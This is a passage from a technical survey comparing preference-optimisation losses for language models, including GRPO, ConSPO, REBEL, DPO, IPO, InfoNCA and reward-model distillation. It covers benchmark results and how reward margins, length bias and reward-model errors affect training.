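| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 38.8% | 49.1% | 49.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 18.4% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 12.9% | 27.4% | 28.6% | 29.2% |

At 32 billion parameters, ConSPO scored 63.0% and GRPO scored 60.2%. The results use each method's best checkpoint, so all are probably somewhat too high, but ConSPO's lead over GRPO is consistent across models.

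The intended mechanism can't explain much of this lead at the chosen settings. With τ = 10, a wrong answer whose average log-probability is one point higher than another's gets only about 11% more weight. One point per token is a very large gap, so all the wrong answers in a group have almost equal weights. The margin of 0.01 changes the weights by less than 0.1%. Removing the margin still lowered average accuracy from 44.4% to 44.1%, and fixing it from the start gave 43.9%, so differences of half a point in these experiments are probably due to chance.

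The total weight of each problem does change. If the scores are nearly equal, a group with k wrong answers has a weight of about k/(k + 1) on the contrast between right and wrong answers.

| Right answers among eight | Weight in GRPO | Weight in ConSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

ConSPO puts more weight on hard problems. Replacing its loss with GRPO's linear contrast lowered accuracy to 42.7%, still 2.7 points above GRPO, so most of the gain came from other changes. One change replaced GRPO's clipped probability ratios with log-probabilities. Every method in this study compares answers within a group, so the study provides no evidence about absolute reward. But ConSPO's lead over GRPO, between 1.8 and 4.4 points, is far larger than the gap between REBEL and A*-PO.

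### Why the task matters

Prompt-level offsets are less of a problem with right-or-wrong rewards, because the expected reward for a problem lies between 0 and 1, while a reward model's average score can vary by many points between prompts. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p. A second answer's reward is a noisy baseline with variance p(1 − p), and a constant baseline of 0.5 has a squared error of (p − 0.5)². The second answer is the better baseline only if p is below about 15% or above about 85%. For problems of medium difficulty, pairing therefore has little advantage over even a crude baseline, which helps to explain why PPO comes so close to REBEL on mathematics.

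Right-or-wrong rewards also produce many pairs with no reward difference. REBEL can still use these pairs. It trains the two answers' log-ratios to be equal, which reduces any gap that earlier training has created between them. But such pairs can't make a right answer more likely than a wrong one, whereas A*-PO doesn't need answers with different rewards in the same batch.

The results also fit the expectation that paired losses do harm mainly when the data is fixed. REBEL sampled new answers throughout its mathematics runs and roughly matched the absolute method. The QRPO experiments used a fixed dataset. In those experiments, absolute targets had the clearest advantage when a stronger model had written the answers, as expected if the paired loss was lowering the probability of good answers.

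The number of responses matters mainly because each one takes compute and memory. A second chat answer adds little to either because it is short, but a long mathematical solution can take thousands of tokens to generate and a lot of memory to train on. A*-PO generates the extra solutions in a separate stage without training, which helps most when training repeats each problem many times. If each problem appears only once, A*-PO generates nine solutions to it and REBEL generates two.

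## Does the size of the reward gap add to knowing which response is better?

When methods train on the same stored pairs, knowing the size of the reward gap, or margin, has added little to knowing which response is better. Some losses that use the margin do worse than losses that use only preference labels. The margin seems to help more when the labels are biased towards longer or shorter responses.

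### What a preference label leaves out

In the running example, A's reward is 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than C's, but both pairs get the same preference label. The label would stay the same if A scored 20.

How often people prefer one response to another can show the size of the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers choose A over B 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and A over C 88% of the time if A's reward is higher by 2. With 100 labels comparing A and B, one could estimate their gap with a standard error of about 0.23. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so a model can learn the size of the gap only by generalising across similar pairs.

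With one label per pair, DPO's loss also keeps falling as D grows, where D is the log-ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) proves that D goes to infinity at the optimum if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. This holds for any KL weight β, which only changes how fast D grows. If the data contain only A and B, with A the better response, any policy that never writes B and sometimes writes A reaches the minimum loss, even if it writes a third response, C, 99% of the time.

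Fisch and colleagues also analyse a simple model that ignores word order. In this model, DPO moves probability from the preferred response to texts that repeat the single word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

### IPO: the same gap for every pair

IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, also trains on labels but gives every pair a finite target:

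loss = (D − 1/(2β))²

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO has no learned reward model, which removes a source of regularisation, so the policy may end up always giving the same response. To address this, IPO replaces the reward in the usual objective with the probability that a response beats one from a fixed policy. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), that fixed policy is the reference policy.

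If the labels always follow a reward model's ranking, this probability equals QRPO's quantile reward, apart from ties, so it doesn't reflect the size of the gaps either.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues show that CoPG becomes IPO if one replaces the rewards in each pair with +1/4 for the better response and −1/4 for the worse one. Every reward gap is then 1/2, and dividing it by β gives IPO's target.

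Equal targets conflict once there are three responses. With β = 1, IPO's target is 0.5 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C, but the first two targets imply that A should be ahead of C by 1. If all three pairs are equally common, the best compromise puts A ahead of C by 0.67. Fisch and colleagues point out that, oddly, adding a label for A over C shrinks the gap between them, which is 1 when the only labels are for A over B and B over C. Reward differences don't conflict in this way. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's.

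In Flet-Berliac and colleagues' bandit problem, IPO converged to a biased policy, but most of that bias comes from the scale set by β. The labels followed Bradley–Terry probabilities, so how often one response was preferred to another reflected the size of the reward gap between them. With β = 0.5, which suits CoPG's larger reward gaps, a calculation shows that IPO converges to probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.22, with a regret of 0.15. With β at about 0.11, its regret would be about 0.001.

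### Losses that restore the margin

Fisch and colleagues' method, reward-model distillation, first trains a reward model on the labels. It then scores both responses in every stored pair and minimises

(r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − βD)²

where D is now the log-ratio of y minus that of y′. This is the squared form of CoPG and the first round of REBEL, which other teams developed independently in the same year. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and it needs to score the data only once.

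NVIDIA's method in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits βD to the reward gap times a scale η. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between the two. Squared distance gives the distillation loss as a special case. The alternative is to use the function σ to turn both numbers into preference probabilities, then minimise the KL divergence between them. With η = 1, the soft label is 0.73 for the pair A and B and 0.88 for the pair A and C, where DPO uses 1 for both.

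Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use soft labels for any number of responses. In their method InfoNCA, response i gets the label

exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α)

For A, B and C with α = 1, the labels are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The policy's predictions use the same formula, with β times the log-ratio in place of r/α, and the loss is the cross-entropy between labels and predictions. As α approaches zero, the best response's label approaches 1, and with two responses the loss becomes DPO's. With η = 1/α, Sun and colleagues' KL loss for several responses equals InfoNCA's up to a constant.

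The table compares the losses on single pairs, with β = η = 1. The starting push is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to D at D = 0, ignoring constant factors.

| Loss | Final D, A and B | Final D, A and C | Starting push, A and B | Starting push, A and C | Starting push, A and B, if A scored 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
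| Distillation | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 19.00 |
| Soft labels | 1 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Soft labels differ between small and medium gaps but are nearly the same for all very large gaps. With the squared loss, a few very large gaps can dominate training.

### Labels and margins on the same pairs

Gao and colleagues compared DPO with the first round of REBEL in their chat experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained both on the same pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five responses from the starting model, as scored by ArmoRM.

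| Measure | Before training | DPO | REBEL, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.9% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 22.6% | 41.6% | 41.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3% | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 8.11 | 8.13 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the finer reward signal helps, but only the length-controlled win rate shows a clear lead, and the results have no error bars. η was also set to 1,000,000 in this round, so REBEL used the margins to weight the updates instead of fitting them.

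The way pairs are chosen may make the size of the reward gap seem less useful than it is. Picking the best and worst of five responses already uses the scores, and it makes the gaps more alike. In the running example, the standard deviation of the gap is 90% of its average for random pairs but 34% for the best and worst of five. A label that treats all gaps as equal therefore loses less information than it would with random pairs.

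Sun and colleagues' test is cleaner in one respect, because its margins are correct by construction. They treated a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge of quality and used it to label the training pairs, supply the margins and evaluate the results. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each training pair had the highest-scoring of several responses and another picked at random. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts and on AlpacaEval's prompts.

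| Loss | Uses the margin? | 8B, held-out | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, held-out | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | No | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Soft labels | Yes | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared distance | Yes | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

The squared loss, which for two responses is REBEL's first-round regression, trailed DPO's win rate by 7 to 10 points. Soft labels were within 3 points of DPO in either direction. The 8B figures are averages of three runs, while each 70B figure comes from one. The squared loss also had a lower average reward than DPO at both sizes, so it did not trail only because win rates ignore the size of a win. But neither measure penalises distance from the reference policy, which may favour DPO because its target has no limit.

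REBEL also did no better than a well-tuned DPO in the chat and code experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, although REBEL's coarse grid of β values may partly explain this.

Chen and colleagues' method, InfoNCA, scored higher than DPO, but mostly because it used more responses per prompt. They trained Mistral 7B with each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. DPO used the best response and a random other one, while InfoNCA used all four with their ratings. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench and 92.4% on an older version of AlpacaEval, compared with 7.34 and 90.6% for DPO. With only two responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 and 90.7%, almost the same as DPO.

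The margin may still matter when training uses many pairs, since some of them are nearly tied. DPO trained on all six pairs of the four responses scored 7.38 and 90.3%, clearly below InfoNCA on the same responses. When DPO instead paired the best response with each of the other three, it beat ordinary DPO in 58.1% of human comparisons, compared with 56.9% for InfoNCA.

Controlling the level of the log-ratios made a larger difference in the same paper. A second method, NCA, trains on each response separately. When it has only preference labels, it pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards log(2)/β, which is above zero, and keeps lowering the rejected response's. Chen and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract's preference pairs and averaged the results over eight tests of reasoning, code and mathematics. The Mixtral 8×7B model averaged 56.3% before training, 50.1% after DPO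 and 57.9% after NCA. The 7B model averaged 24.5%, 25.5% and 35.7%. DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses, while NCA raised it. For stored correct solutions, an absolute target seems to have helped without any information about the size of the reward gap.

### Length bias

In Gao and colleagues' test, REBEL led DPO only after correction for length, which suggests that REBEL won about as often as DPO but with shorter answers. ArmoRM's developers trained it to counteract the common bias towards long responses, but labels that record only which response scored higher can bring that bias back. Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs by 0.1 points each and loses the other 40 by 0.15 points each. The average reward gap between longer and shorter responses is zero, but the labels favour the longer response 60 to 40.

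Matrenok and colleagues looked for this effect in their best Llama models on the Magpie-Air dataset. They compared each answer's length with that of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, then checked whether longer answers had a higher implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio. They did under DPO and SimPO, which trained on labels derived from ArmoRM's scores. There was little or no trend under REBEL and QRPO, which trained on the scores themselves. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its implicit reward rose with length just as strongly.

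Matrenok and colleagues suggest that DPO and SimPO lost ArmoRM's length correction when they turned its scores into labels. This fits REBEL, but it can't fully explain QRPO's result, because QRPO's rewards on Magpie-Air were only 0 or 1 and so had no margin either. The absence of a trend also doesn't guarantee short answers. On UltraFeedback, correcting for length lowered the QRPO-trained Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate by almost 16 points, so many of its wins probably came from length.

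Fisch and colleagues varied the length bias on TL;DR. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human comparisons and relabelled every pair with it, so they could measure the true reward of any summary. From the relabelled pairs they built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the longer summary winning 20% of the pairs in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. For distillation, they trained a new reward model on each set, so this model learned from the same biased labels as DPO and IPO.

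Distillation beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half of the pairs, and also when it won more than 60%. The first case was harder because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. The new reward models had no labels that DPO lacked, so their margins added no outside information. The gain probably came from how a reward model generalises across pairs. A finite target alone doesn't seem to be enough, since IPO has one too.

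The gain nearly disappeared with unbiased labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties.

### When the gaps are wrong

Training on the size of the reward gap adds a source of error, because a reward model can rank two responses correctly and still give the wrong gap between them. If it doubles every gap, the effect is the same as halving β, so tuning β can correct it, but errors that inflate only some of the gaps are more dangerous.

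Suppose plain answers are better than flattering ones. In 95 of 100 pairs, the reward model scores the plain answer 1 point higher, but in the other five it scores the flattering answer 20 points higher. With the squared loss, the initial pushes add up to 95 towards plain answers and 100 towards flattering ones, so training begins by encouraging flattery. With labels, the pushes favour plain answers 95 to 5, and with soft labels about 22 to 2.5.

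Bounding the reward is one protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) traces over-optimisation in DPO to an unbounded implicit reward that can outweigh the KL penalty, and contrasts it with IPO's bounded preferences. QRPO's quantile reward is also bounded. How much this helps depends on β, because a reward between 0 and 1 allows log-ratio gaps of up to 1/β. This limit is 10 when β = 0.1, but more than 3,300 when β = 0.0003, the value that gave QRPO its best chat results.

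Bounding also can't correct a reward model that ranks responses wrongly. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on the judge's labels and using it in place of the judge. The policy generated four new responses per prompt. They compared soft labels with the squared loss, which is equivalent to RLOO in this setting. The table gives win rates over the starting model on the held-out prompts, according to the true judge.

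| Policy | Soft labels, true judge's scores | RLOO, true judge's scores | Soft labels, learned scores | RLOO, learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 78.6% | 77.9% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| 70B | 85.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 52.6% |

Soft labels did better than RLOO with the true judge's scores, especially for the larger model, and training was more stable. With learned scores, both methods barely improved on the starting model, and the learned reward kept rising during training while the true reward fell. DPO reached 70.5% and 81.7% when trained on the stored labels alone, so learning a reward model from labels and then optimising its margins on new responses was much worse than using the labels directly. The use of new responses probably matters as much to this result as the use of margins. Distillation on TL;DR also used a learned reward model, but only to score stored summaries, so the policy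 couldn't exploit the model's mistakes with new summaries.

Another protection is to use several reward models. In the TL;DR experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models for each training set, each on a subset in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the pairs. For each batch, they trained the policy to fit the reward gaps of whichever model it already matched best, and added a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The loss uses only reward gaps, so different offsets in the five models cancel.

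The ensemble generally did better than a single reward model when shorter summaries won most of the pairs. In those cases, the policy often matched a model whose length bias was the opposite of the training set's. But Fisch and colleagues had introduced the length bias themselves and built this ensemble around it. When they instead used checkpoints from one reward model's training as the ensemble, they saw no gain.
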